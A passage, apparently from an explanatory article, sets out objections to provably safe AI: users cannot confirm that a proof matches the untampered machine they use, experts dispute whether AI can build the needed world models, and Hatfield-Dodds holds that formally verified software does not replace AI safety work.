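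Dickson raises a practical problem that better models would not solve. A user who receives a valid proof about a machine still has to know that the proof describes the machine they are using, and that this machine has no altered circuits or hidden access. The user cannot check this at all for a chatbot on a distant server. Dalrymple and colleagues hope for hardware that reveals tampering, built from simple parts with their own proofs. Until such hardware exists, users would have to rely on inspections.

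The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Dalrymple and colleagues expect it to automate much of proof finding and to help write world models and specifications. Dickson accepts that AI will improve theorem proving but sees little evidence that it will soon produce the models. The braking, runway and chatbot examples in this section suggest that the models matter more than the proofs, because the proof worked in each case. An AI could draft a better model of the road or the camera, but people would still have to test that model against the world, and they could still miss a rare case.

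Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write formally verified software, but he does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He thinks developers who offered only such software would lose out to those who build generally capable AI.
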